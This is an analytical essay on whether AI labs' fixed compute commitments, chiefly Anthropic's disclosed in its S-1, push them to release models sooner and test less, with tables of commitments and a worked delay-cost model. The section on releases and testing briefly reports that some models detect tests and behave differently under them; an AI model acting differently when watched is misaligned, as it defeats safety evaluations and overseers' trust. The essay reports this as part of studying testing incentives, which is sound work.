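# Capacity commitments as pressure to deploy AI products faster and more broadly

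## The claim and the terms it uses

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, must pay for much of its computing whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can cut their usage at short notice. These terms became public on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the company's future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and much of that revenue came under contracts that let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has also signed very large computing contracts.

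A claim about safety starts from this mismatch. If the bill stays the same however little a firm sells, the firm has a reason to hurry. It may release models more often, widen free access, and roll out agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools and accounts) before it has tested them properly. Spelled out, the claim has five premises:

1. AI firms owe fixed sums for computing.
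2. Some of that computing would lie idle without new demand.
3. Filling it with products is the best use open to the firm.
4. Firms therefore release models sooner, and to more people, than they otherwise would.
5. Doing so shortens testing and speeds up the whole industry.

Any of these premises can be false while the others are true. A firm may owe a fixed sum but have no spare computing capacity, or it may have spare capacity and a better use for it than a new product. It may also release products quickly for reasons unrelated to its computing bill, so a fast release schedule alone is weak evidence for the claim. The last premise combines two effects that could occur separately, since one firm could test less without the rest of the industry moving faster.

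### Compute and what firms do with it

Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which firms use to train and run AI models. Training builds a model by adjusting it over large amounts of data. Inference is running a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. Firms measure inference in tokens, units of text about the length of a short word, and usually charge by the token.

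Serving customers is one use for compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds two more: capability research, which trains stronger models and looks for better methods, and safety research, which includes testing. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model in which a lab splits a committed stock of compute among these three uses. No compute in the model sits idle, so using more for safety research leaves less for customers or capability research.

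The claim depends on the premise that products are the best use of spare capacity. A lab with chips it does not need for customers could, for the same bill, train a larger model on them or test its existing models more thoroughly. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, by Herrera and Kahn's account, and $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers. Research can also use capacity that would otherwise sit idle in quiet hours. According to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. The premise holds only if revenue from customers is worth more to the firm than the research it displaces. That is plausible for a firm short of cash, because research brings in no money in time for this quarter's bill, but much less obvious for a firm that can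 easily borrow or sell shares.

### Paying for capacity and using it

A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for an agreed amount whether or not the buyer uses all of it. With ordinary cloud computing, the customer pays for what it uses, so the cost falls when demand does. *The Utilization Assumption*, a commentator's essay on Substack, compares an idle hour on a chip under take-or-pay to an empty airline seat at takeoff. The firm has already paid for the hour and cannot sell it later.

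Utilisation is the share of available compute in use over a period, and when the bill is fixed, it determines the cost per token. If a contract costs C and the chips could produce N tokens at full use, each token costs C/(uN) at utilisation u. The cost per token at 20% utilisation is five times the cost at full use, and at 60% it is about 1.7 times. The essay works through these figures for a $100 million, three-year contract and concludes that raising utilisation matters more than negotiating a lower price. A 20% discount saves less than raising utilisation from 20% to 30%, which cuts the cost per token by a third.

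A chip may appear 90% busy on a dashboard while doing only 35% of the useful arithmetic it could do, because it spends time waiting for memory or for other chips. A low arithmetic figure points to an engineering problem that more customers would not fix.

Fixed costs can also work in the firm's favour. Anthropic's computing costs fell steeply as a proportion of revenue between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) relays the company's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. Capacity commitments that would hurt a firm in a slump also make growth unusually profitable, and that prospect can make the firm want to expand even when it has no idle chips.

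Discussions of idle compute often run together three situations that put quite different pressures on a firm.

**Contracted capacity** is compute that a firm has agreed to buy or lease for a future period, and much of it does not exist yet. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* distinguishes "booked" compute from "billed" compute, because payments generally start on delivery and a very large data centre can take 24 to 36 months to build. Some sellers want money earlier. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, collects an average of 15% to 25% of a contract's value in advance, according to *The Utilization Assumption*. So a firm can have an enormous amount of booked compute and still face a shortage. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, count $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as conditional or terminable, of which the company expects only $4.3 billion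 to fall due by the end of September 2027. Meanwhile, Anthropic was buying about $5.0 billion of costlier short-term compute in a single quarter because demand had exceeded its long-term supply. The analyst Nick Patience, writing on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, was still waiting to learn how much of the roughly $70 billion due over the following year would pay for capacity in service. A firm has no capacity to fill in a data centre that hasn't been built, but it may have a reason to build up demand before the centre opens.

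**Delivered but unused.** The claim properly applies only to this case. The relevant idle capacity is compute that a firm has received and pays for but can't put to any use worth the running cost. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) defines idle compute more loosely, as anything switched off or not in use. That includes spare chips kept ready for breakdowns, downtime, and new racks that have yet to start work. Even a firm with unlimited demand would have some compute idle for these reasons, and launching a product would not change that. A firm with truly idle chips also has alternatives to deploying more products. Gradient Flow lists raising more capital, renegotiating the contract and subleasing the surplus.

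**Used at a loss.** A firm may keep every chip busy and still lose money if customers pay less than the full cost of serving them. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a steady fall in the price per token for any given level of model ability, while a large part of the cost is the hardware, spread over its working life. Selling below full cost can be sensible when that hardware cost is fixed, because any price above the avoidable cost (what the firm would save by not serving the customer) reduces the loss. But if a full data centre loses money, the problem is prices or efficiency, so more users at the old price would not help, though a better model that commands a higher price might.

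### Releases and testing

Release cadence is how often a firm releases new models, measured by the time between releases. Pre-release testing checks a finished or nearly finished model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before the public can use it. Release cadence is not a reliable guide to how much testing a firm does, though people tend to treat it as one. A firm could release a model every month and still test each one for three months, if it tested several at once. Testing time is also an imperfect measure of thoroughness. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and extra weeks of the same tests would reveal little about such a model.

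If a firm has chips standing unused, the compute for safety tests costs it almost nothing. Delaying a release to run those tests can still be expensive, because the firm owes the same amount for capacity while the product earns nothing. So the claim has to be about the calendar time that testing takes, not the compute it uses.

Wider release does not necessarily speed up the industry, because compute that serves customers is not available for research. Larsen and Dean, who work on AI forecasting and policy at the AI Futures Project, propose moving compute towards customers as a way to *slow* AI progress. In their made-up example, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51% while the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%. A firm that filled its data centres with users at the expense of research would be doing part of what they recommend. If wider release does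 speed up the industry, it must do so in some other way, such as by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips or by prompting rivals to release their own products sooner.

### Rivalry and investors as alternative explanations

Two other accounts predict much the same behaviour without referring to computing contracts. One is rivalry, where firms hurry because a competitor may get to market first. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's reading of that year's international scientific assessment, describes companies under competitive pressure trading off speed to market against thorough safety testing.

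The other is investors' demand for growth. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises prospective shareholders to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Anthropic has some protection from this demand because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) combines both accounts in describing "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash".

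The three explanations do part company on some points:

| | Fixed computing bills | Rivalry | Investors' demand for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| When firms should hurry most | When new data centres open ahead of demand | When a competitor has just released a model or is about to | Before a share sale, a funding round or quarterly results |
| Which firms should hurry most | Those with large take-or-pay contracts and chips to spare | Those with close competitors, whatever they owe | Those that need to raise money or support a high share price |
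| What a shortage of compute should do | Remove most of the pressure | Leave the pressure in place | Leave the pressure in place |
| Which products should come first | Those that soak up a lot of compute, even at low prices | Those that match or beat a rival's | Those that lift reported revenue or user numbers |

A shortage of computing capacity is probably the most useful test. If firms rush out products while they are turning customers away, their capacity contracts are unlikely to be the reason. The evidence is often ambiguous. Axios reported that when Anthropic capped usage during peak hours in spring 2026, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. OpenAI may have had unused chips, or it may have seen a chance to win over a rival's frustrated customers. We could tell which only by knowing how much of its capacity was in use at the time.

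The pressures these accounts describe can also reinforce one another. A firm that fears its rivals may sign for more compute than it can be sure of using, and investors who paid for the compute will want a return. The contracts would then add to pressure that already existed. It is also uncertain whether they would raise or lower safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models a race between identical competitors and finds that cheaper compute raises safety only if a uniform increase in spending improves safety faster than it improves performance. Chips that a firm has already paid for are about the cheapest compute it can use, so in this model a stock of them could make the race safer or more dangerous.

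### Who has made the claim

Few sources state the whole claim explicitly. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), a September article in Axios, comes closest among major outlets. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, and writes that the leading labs must "generate a profit on that investment, which means outpacing competitors". She presents this as a reason why labs may put speed ahead of safety. But the $7 trillion is investment across the industry, not any firm's contractual debt. She also names rivalry and the valuations of companies about to list in the same few lines, and her argument does not depend on idle capacity.

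The closest thing to a company statement of the claim is in Anthropic's S-1, which told investors that the company must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. This acknowledges pressure to grow, but it doesn't specify whether growth would come from earlier releases, higher prices or longer contracts. Anthropic has been steering business customers towards multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments. OpenAI has a similar offering called Guaranteed Capacity, which Curry (2026) describes in *OpenAI Turns AI's Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* as a way for customers to secure compute by making commitments of their own. Such deals reduce the mismatch without requiring a new model.

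*The Utilization Assumption* makes a similar economic argument, that product decisions determine whether a computing contract pays off. It does not discuss safety testing, and most of the remedies it suggests are engineering ones, such as grouping requests or sending easy questions to cheaper models. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius, a cloud company that sells compute, said in remarks published by The Information that "We're generating demand as we build capacity", though he was talking about finding customers to rent chips. In an earlier, related claim, the AI Now Institute (2023) argued that concentration in the supply of compute had cloud providers "racing to release products before they're ready for widespread use", but the motive it described was to protect a dominant position.

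Executives who worry publicly about haste tend to blame competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", which could include the pressure to cover computing bills but does not mention it specifically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called that race "very real" and added that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, the pressure to cover those bills does not always determine what the company does, although Amodei has an interest in saying this.

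In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) rejects the claim's premise. He thinks agents consume so many tokens that "we really do need all of the compute that is being built". He also thinks slower progress would help the leading labs commercially by giving them time to deal with problems that rapid improvement has created. If so, a lab could owe hundreds of billions of dollars for compute and still profit from a slower pace.

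## What AI firms have promised to pay for computing

OpenAI and Anthropic have each signed contracts for roughly $700 billion of computing, according to estimates in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). The estimates count every contract at its full stated value, even when that value is only a maximum, so actual payments may be much lower than the $1.57 trillion in the title. Most of OpenAI's contracts are private, so outsiders don't know how much of its total it could avoid paying.

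Published totals for the same company differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because people count different things:

| Firm | Total | Date | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $475 billion | 26 October 2026 | Future cloud purchases |
| Anthropic | $542–567 billion | 26 October 2026 | One group of deals, plus capacity on Google's chips |
| Anthropic | Up to $750 billion | 26 October 2026 | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
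| Anthropic | $895.4 billion | 2 November 2026 | The company's own total for purchases and leases |
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | 10 November 2026 | The same, updated |
| OpenAI | About $600 billion | February 2026 | Target for spending on compute by 2030 |
| OpenAI | $750 billion | July 2026 | Projected spending on compute by 2030 |
| OpenAI | About $856 billion | July 2026 | Projected spending on compute and infrastructure, 2026–2030 |
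| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | 14 November 2026 | Signed contracts at face value |

### Why Anthropic's totals differ

Anthropic left its own total blank in its October filing, so reporters added up the parts. Herrera and Kahn calculated $475 billion in cloud purchases, including $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, and describe both figures as minimums. But under the contract terms Zinner sets out, only the Amazon, Google and Microsoft portions of the $389.9 billion are minimums. The other $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic could pay for its SpaceX lease, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Without that lease, the $475 billion falls to about $355 billion.

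Their upper figure of $750 billion includes chip leases. The same number results from adding two items that Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*: $125.2 billion of rent over five years for data centres that Anthropic is setting up with partners, and up to $150 billion for capacity on Google's own AI chips between 2028 and 2031. Forlini's total of $542–567 billion combines the Google-chip capacity with $417 billion of other deals. Working from the same filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

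On 2 November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in computing commitments, a figure it had previously left blank. The total covers both purchases and leases, including deals signed after 30 September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Most of the apparent jump in one week therefore seems to come from a change in what was counted, but some of it was new, because the minimum payment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion.

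About half of that total, $451.2 billion, is estimated rent on leases that had not started by 30 September. According to AIStockWire, some of those leases allow termination or depend on conditions such as the landlord obtaining permits or finance. But Anthropic leaves the Google-chip capacity out of its table of obligations, so its total commitments may exceed $900.9 billion. AIStockWire's count for Anthropic is lower, at $671.5 billion, because it excludes data-centre leases. A tenant often resells leased capacity as cloud computing, so counting both contracts could count the same money twice.

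Much of the total is recent. AIStockWire traced $245 billion of it to contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June 2026, when the company already knew how fast its revenue was growing. These commitments are partly a response to demand, so they are harder to treat as outside pressure on the company to seek demand.

### OpenAI's plans and its contracts

The three most widely quoted OpenAI figures are spending plans. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute by 2030, which it presented as more moderate than its earlier ambitions. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company had raised its projection to $750 billion by July. A presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal gave about $856 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*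 (Stan, 2026) points out that the presentation covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so a wider definition may account for part of the difference from February, and could also explain why the two July figures are more than $100 billion apart.

OpenAI can revise a plan without breaking a contract. AIStockWire's total of $730.4 billion is closer to what OpenAI has agreed to, though it also includes maximums. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of it, Microsoft for $250 billion and, by subtraction, Amazon for about $138 billion. The public documents for these three contracts, which total $688 billion, don't give the cancellation terms, so the contracts could be strictly take-or-pay or have generous exits. OpenAI can cancel part of the remaining $42.4 billion, which it has promised to CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras. It is therefore much harder to show that OpenAI's bill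 is fixed than that Anthropic's is.

OpenAI seems more exposed than Anthropic if its revenue disappoints. OpenAI's July presentation shows revenue rising from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Spending of $856 billion over five years averages $171 billion a year, nearly five times the 2026 revenue. OpenAI expected to use $278 billion more cash than it brought in over the period. That was less than the $305 billion it projected in May, even though its planned computing had grown, because partners are financing much of the construction. Under this plan, OpenAI has to keep raising money from investors and lenders, whatever its contracts allow.

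In April 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was worried about how the company would pay for future computing contracts. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, called the report "ridiculous", but both had an interest in reassuring investors, so their denial doesn't settle whether it was accurate. Even if it was, worrying about future bills is part of a finance chief's job, and the report wouldn't show that the worry led OpenAI to release a product sooner. OpenAI could also have responded by signing fewer contracts, though its projected spending rose over the next three months.

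### What the cloud companies owe and are owed

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle are mainly the ones being paid under these contracts. They also owe money for buildings, chips and capacity that they rent from others, and headline writers sometimes confuse these obligations with the payments the companies are due to receive.

- **Microsoft** has about $300 billion coming from the two AI labs, mostly OpenAI's $250 billion commitment. It is also a buyer, with $70.9 billion of contracts for computing from other suppliers.
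- **Amazon** reported a cloud backlog of roughly $578 billion at 30 September 2026, meaning work that customers had contracted for and Amazon had yet to deliver. The two labs have signed contracts with it worth $248 billion. Amazon in turn owes about $165 billion on leases that have not started, a figure given in Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.
- **Alphabet**, which owns Google, has at least $121.3 billion coming from Anthropic, before any of the extra capacity on Google's chips. It has also agreed to put more money into Anthropic.
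- **Oracle** has about $300 billion coming in AIStockWire's count, all of it from OpenAI.
- **Meta** appears as a buyer, with $65.2 billion of contracts. It would have to fill that capacity with its own products and research or find someone to take it over.

A cloud company with a minimum-purchase contract gets paid even if the lab leaves the chips idle, so it has little need to launch products to fill them. The lab bears the risk of weak demand unless it runs out of money. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have a contractual right to payment but no assurance that Anthropic will be able to pay. This matters particularly to Amazon, because Anthropic's minimum alone equals about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog.

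### How binding the promises are

Payment generally starts on delivery, so a delay postpones both the bill and the capacity, and the firm has no reason to look for extra users in the meantime. Microsoft, for example, told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. Under its contract with Microsoft, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

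After delivery, the minimum spend matters most. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. These sums are due "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, which the industry calls a true-up.

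Suppose a firm has promised to spend $10 billion on computing but needs only $7 billion worth. It pays $10 billion either way, so it can use another $3 billion worth at no extra charge from the supplier. A firm with the same contract that needs $12 billion worth has passed its minimum and pays for each extra hour. The commitment therefore gives only the first firm an incentive to deploy AI products faster and more broadly.

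It isn't clear which of these firms Anthropic resembles. Sean calculates that its three minimums come to roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion at a yearly rate, but some of that went to other suppliers. A true-up that compared spending with the minimum every year would also put pressure on the firm every year, whereas a single true-up at the end of the contract would leave it time to catch up.

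Exit clauses vary widely. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Anthropic can leave the Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, but not because demand is weak. No other buyer on AIStockWire's list has a contract marked non-cancellable. This is probably because Anthropic had to disclose so much before selling shares, and other firms may have signed equally strict terms without disclosing them.

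The parties can renegotiate even a contract that has no exit. Anthropic and Google signed their current agreement in March 2026 and kept amending it until October. The minimum commitment rose that October, so the amendments aren't evidence that Google would agree to lower it. Still, a supplier might prefer a smaller or slower payment to suing a customer that can't pay. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic, and a default would reduce the value of their stakes. A firm can therefore expect some flexibility in a crisis, but it could hardly count on it when planning next quarter's releases.

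### Separate companies, guarantees and supplier loans

Some of the chips the labs use belong to companies that exist only to own them. *Anthropic's S-1*, which the investment platform Augment compiled from public reports before the filing came out, describes a deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A separate company would borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If the chips turned out to be worth less than expected, Broadcom, a chip supplier, would cover some of the losses of the lenders taking the least risk. The parties had not publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

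In an arrangement like this, the separate company holds the debt, which may not appear on the lab's balance sheet. This can make the lab look less indebted, but the lab still owes rent, the fixed payment that matters for its decisions.

Guarantees from third parties also leave the lab's obligation in place. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project With as Much as* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would support a data-centre project in Pike County, Ohio, with up to $105 billion. OpenAI has agreed to take up to roughly 8 gigawatts of capacity there, and the first tenth of that capacity should come online by 2028. Support from a company as rich as Nvidia can reassure the project's financiers, who might refuse to rely on OpenAI alone, so it may allow a lab to take on larger commitments than its own finances would support.

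Other deals postpone payment. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of cash rent for chips. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that interest is added to the debt each quarter. At 9% a year, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.3 billion in three years. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. Notes like these make it easier to go a year without new revenue, but they increase the later payments.

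Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing through 2030, part of which depends on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. Google can defer that part if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, so a slowdown could delay funding when Anthropic most needed it. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, and it had drawn none of the financing by the end of June 2026. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion depends instead on computing capacity, and becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed milestones.

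### Fixed bills and cancellable customers

Anthropic is due to pay $70.7 billion of its $900.9 billion in computing commitments in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It could avoid some of that if the sum includes payments to SpaceX for the later months, because it can give notice on its SpaceX lease from early 2027.

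Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion annualised. Its computing commitments for the coming year equal about 104% of that annualised figure. If sales stopped growing, these commitments would slightly exceed revenue, leaving no revenue for salaries or for any extra computing the company rented at short notice.

But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then rose 47% between the second and third. Computing took about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. To pay a $70.7 billion bill without that share rising, Anthropic would need about $122 billion of revenue over the year, 80% more than its third-quarter pace. Two more quarters of 47% growth would take revenue past that annual rate, but the company told investors to "expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

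Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. If that sum includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, well above Anthropic's present annualised revenue. The rest is due between 2031 and 2045, at a much lower yearly average. Any pressure from these commitments should therefore be strongest in the late 2020s. It would affect releases in 2026 only if managers were already preparing for those years.

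At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's customers were contractually committed to paying it about $10.8 billion, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The $475 billion of cloud purchases Anthropic has committed to is 44 times as much, or about 33 times without the SpaceX lease. Anthropic therefore warned investors that it must grow rapidly "in order to generate the cash flows necessary to satisfy these commitments".

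The 44-to-one ratio exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it compares purchases spread over many years with sales to customers who mostly pay as they go, and who may stay for years even though they are free to leave. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of 30 September, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But that growth came during a boom, and the contracts would matter most if demand fell. If a better or cheaper rival model led many customers to cut their usage at once, Anthropic would still owe the same minimum payments.

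At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that buying too little computing would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. The company therefore planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expected. If it still does, its commitments should be affordable in all but the worst tenth of cases. But it has signed up for much more computing since then, and outsiders can't check its current 10th-percentile forecast.

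Anthropic's cash makes its commitments easier to meet than the comparison with revenue suggests. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments, enough to cover the coming year's commitments almost twice over with no revenue. It could also borrow $14.8 billion under an existing credit agreement. In November it went public in a share sale worth $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though Anthropic receives nothing from any shares that existing owners sold.

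If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion, $163 billion less than the commitments it expects to incur by then. Its September reserves would cover about four-fifths of the gap, and the proceeds of the share sale might cover the rest. Because the company would also have to pay its staff and other expenses, it could not go four years without revenue growth, but it could afford to delay a model by a few months. As of late 2026, the contracts therefore give Anthropic a strong reason to want growth over several years, but they do little to explain why it would rush any particular release.

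## How a fixed computing bill can change a release decision

Economics textbooks offer a simple objection to the claim, which is that a firm's decisions should not depend on sunk costs, the money it must pay whatever it does. Suppose a lab owes $100 million for this week's computing and has a new model almost ready. It owes the same amount whether it releases the model today or waits a week, so the bill gives it no reason to prefer either date. By this reasoning, a lab that owes hundreds of billions of dollars should choose the same release date as one that owes nothing.

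The objection is right about the size of the bill, but a contract can change how much a firm saves by waiting. A lab that pays by use saves on computing while it delays a release, whereas a lab with a take-or-pay contract and no other use for its chips saves nothing, so each week of delay costs it more.

### The cost of a week's delay

By releasing a model one week later, a firm gives up profit of

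ΔQ × (p − v) + Q × Δp

Q is what the old model already sells each week, measured in units of computing, and ΔQ is the number of extra units the new model would sell. The price per unit is p, and Δp is the price rise that the new model allows on existing sales. Finally, v is what the firm saves or earns on a unit it does not sell. The total bill appears nowhere in the formula, just as the textbooks say. (If the new model raised both sales and prices, the extra units would also sell at the higher price, which would add ΔQ × Δp.)

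A hypothetical firm has capacity of 100 units a week, each costing $1 million. It sells 70 units at $1.5 million each with its old model and would sell 90 at the same price with its new one. In the last row of the table, the firm instead already sells all 100 units with the old model, and the new one would only raise the price to $1.6 million.

| Situation | v | Weekly profit, old model | Weekly profit, new model | Cost of a week's delay |
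|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pays by use | $1m | $35m | $45m | $10m |
| Take-or-pay, no other use for spare units | $0 | $5m | $35m | $30m |
| Take-or-pay, spare units resold at $0.6m | $0.6m | $23m | $41m | $18m |
| All units already sold, either contract | No effect | $50m | $60m | $10m |

A take-or-pay contract triples the cost of a week's delay, from $10 million to $30 million, if the firm has no other use for the chips. A bigger bill would not raise that cost further. At a contract price of $1.2 million a unit, the firm would lose $15 million a week with the old model and make $15 million with the new one, so a week's delay would still cost $30 million.

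The contract adds $20 million to the cost of delay because the new model would fill 20 spare units that cost $1 million each. If the firm has no spare units, the contract adds nothing to that cost. Anthropic could be in that position, since Morningstar warns that late data centres could force it to limit usage. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year average about $1.4 billion a week. If a tenth of that capacity were idle and a new model would fill it, the contracts would add about $140 million to the cost of each week's delay.

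Take-or-pay makes the most difference to products that barely cover their computing costs. In the example, customers pay only 1.5 times the cost of the computing they use. According to Herrera and Kahn, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens, which is nearly $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of that computing. At this ratio, for each dollar of computing a sale would have used, losing the sale reduces profit by about $5.80 if the firm pays by use and $6.80 under take-or-pay, only 17% more. The ratio is an average, and extra customers may bring in less than existing ones, but it suggests that Anthropic would lose a lot by delaying a popular model under any contract.

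A firm can also use spare chips for research. If the research is worth $1 million a unit, delay costs $10 million, just as it does when the firm pays by use. If the research is worth more than $1.5 million a unit, the firm would rather keep the chips for research than sell the extra units. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, so it may value research computing highly.

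Under a contract with a yearly minimum, v depends on whether the firm expects to reach that minimum. A firm saves $1 million on each unused unit if it is sure to pass the minimum, and nothing if it is sure to fall short. A firm with a 50% chance of falling short should set v at $0.5 million, which makes the cost of delay $20 million. A few weeks of low use therefore put little pressure on a firm that expects to pass the minimum by the end of the year.

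### When another week of testing is worthwhile

Suppose an accident would do $5 billion of harm, and one more week of testing would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. On average, the extra week would prevent $50 million of harm. If the firm would bear 40% of the harm, its own gain from testing is $20 million.

The firm will run the extra tests if it pays by use, if it can resell spare units at $0.6 million, or if it has already sold all its capacity, because delay costs at most $18 million in each case. If it has a take-or-pay contract and no other use for the chips, delay costs $30 million, so it will release the model without the extra tests.

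Testing gains society $50 million, but customers lose the extra service they would have had during the wait. They would have paid $30 million for it, and it may be worth more to them than that. Testing is still better for society unless the lost service is worth more than $50 million to them.

For many firms, the contract would not change the decision. A firm that pays by use will test for the extra week if it bears at least 20% of the harm, while one with idle take-or-pay chips will do so only if it bears at least 60%. A firm that bears 10% will skip the extra week under either contract, and one that bears 80% will test under either.

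A firm also chooses how long to test. The firm will probably find fewer problems in each extra week than in the one before, so a higher cost of delay would usually make it stop sooner rather than skip testing altogether. It could also use idle chips to run more tests at once and finish sooner, though they can't speed up work that depends on outside experts.

A firm may avoid paying for part of the harm it causes because it doesn't have enough money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, but that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors. Anthropic's reserves have since grown to several times $20 billion.

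However, no company can pay more than it is worth, and some possible disasters would do far more damage than that. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A firm can also avoid paying when victims cannot prove that it caused the harm, which Trout expects to be common when many AI systems interact. But directors may choose to count harm that the firm would never have to pay for. Anthropic's directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects, and if they do, the company should test more than the formula predicts.

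### Shortage of cash and fear of default

The size of the bill does matter if the firm might be unable to pay it. If the firm defaults, creditors may take over or close the business, and the owners can lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Suppose a week's delay raises the chance of default by 0.1 percentage points, and the owners would lose a business worth $50 billion. The added risk would then raise the expected cost of delay by $50 million, more than any of the costs in the table.

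Evans and Gilpatric, two economists whose work Trout summarises, model a firm that could go bankrupt either because its profits are too low or because an accident leaves it with damages it can't pay. When low profits are the main danger, the firm spends too little on preventing accidents, because that spending makes bankruptcy more likely. When damages are the main danger, it may spend more than is efficient, because an accident could end the business. A large computing bill increases the danger from low profits, so in this model it should lead the firm to spend less on preventing accidents.

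Two of the model's assumptions fit AI releases poorly. Evans and Gilpatric, who had pollution in mind, assume that prevention only costs the firm money, but customers may pay more for a safer AI product. They also assume that a firm's possible profits cluster around a single most likely level, which they concede may not hold for a major product launch that could either succeed or fail. In that case, a poorer firm is not always less careful.

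Anthropic shows few signs of a cash shortage. It has large reserves and, by Mowshowitz's count, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Even at $140 million, a week of delay would use only about a thousandth of its cash.

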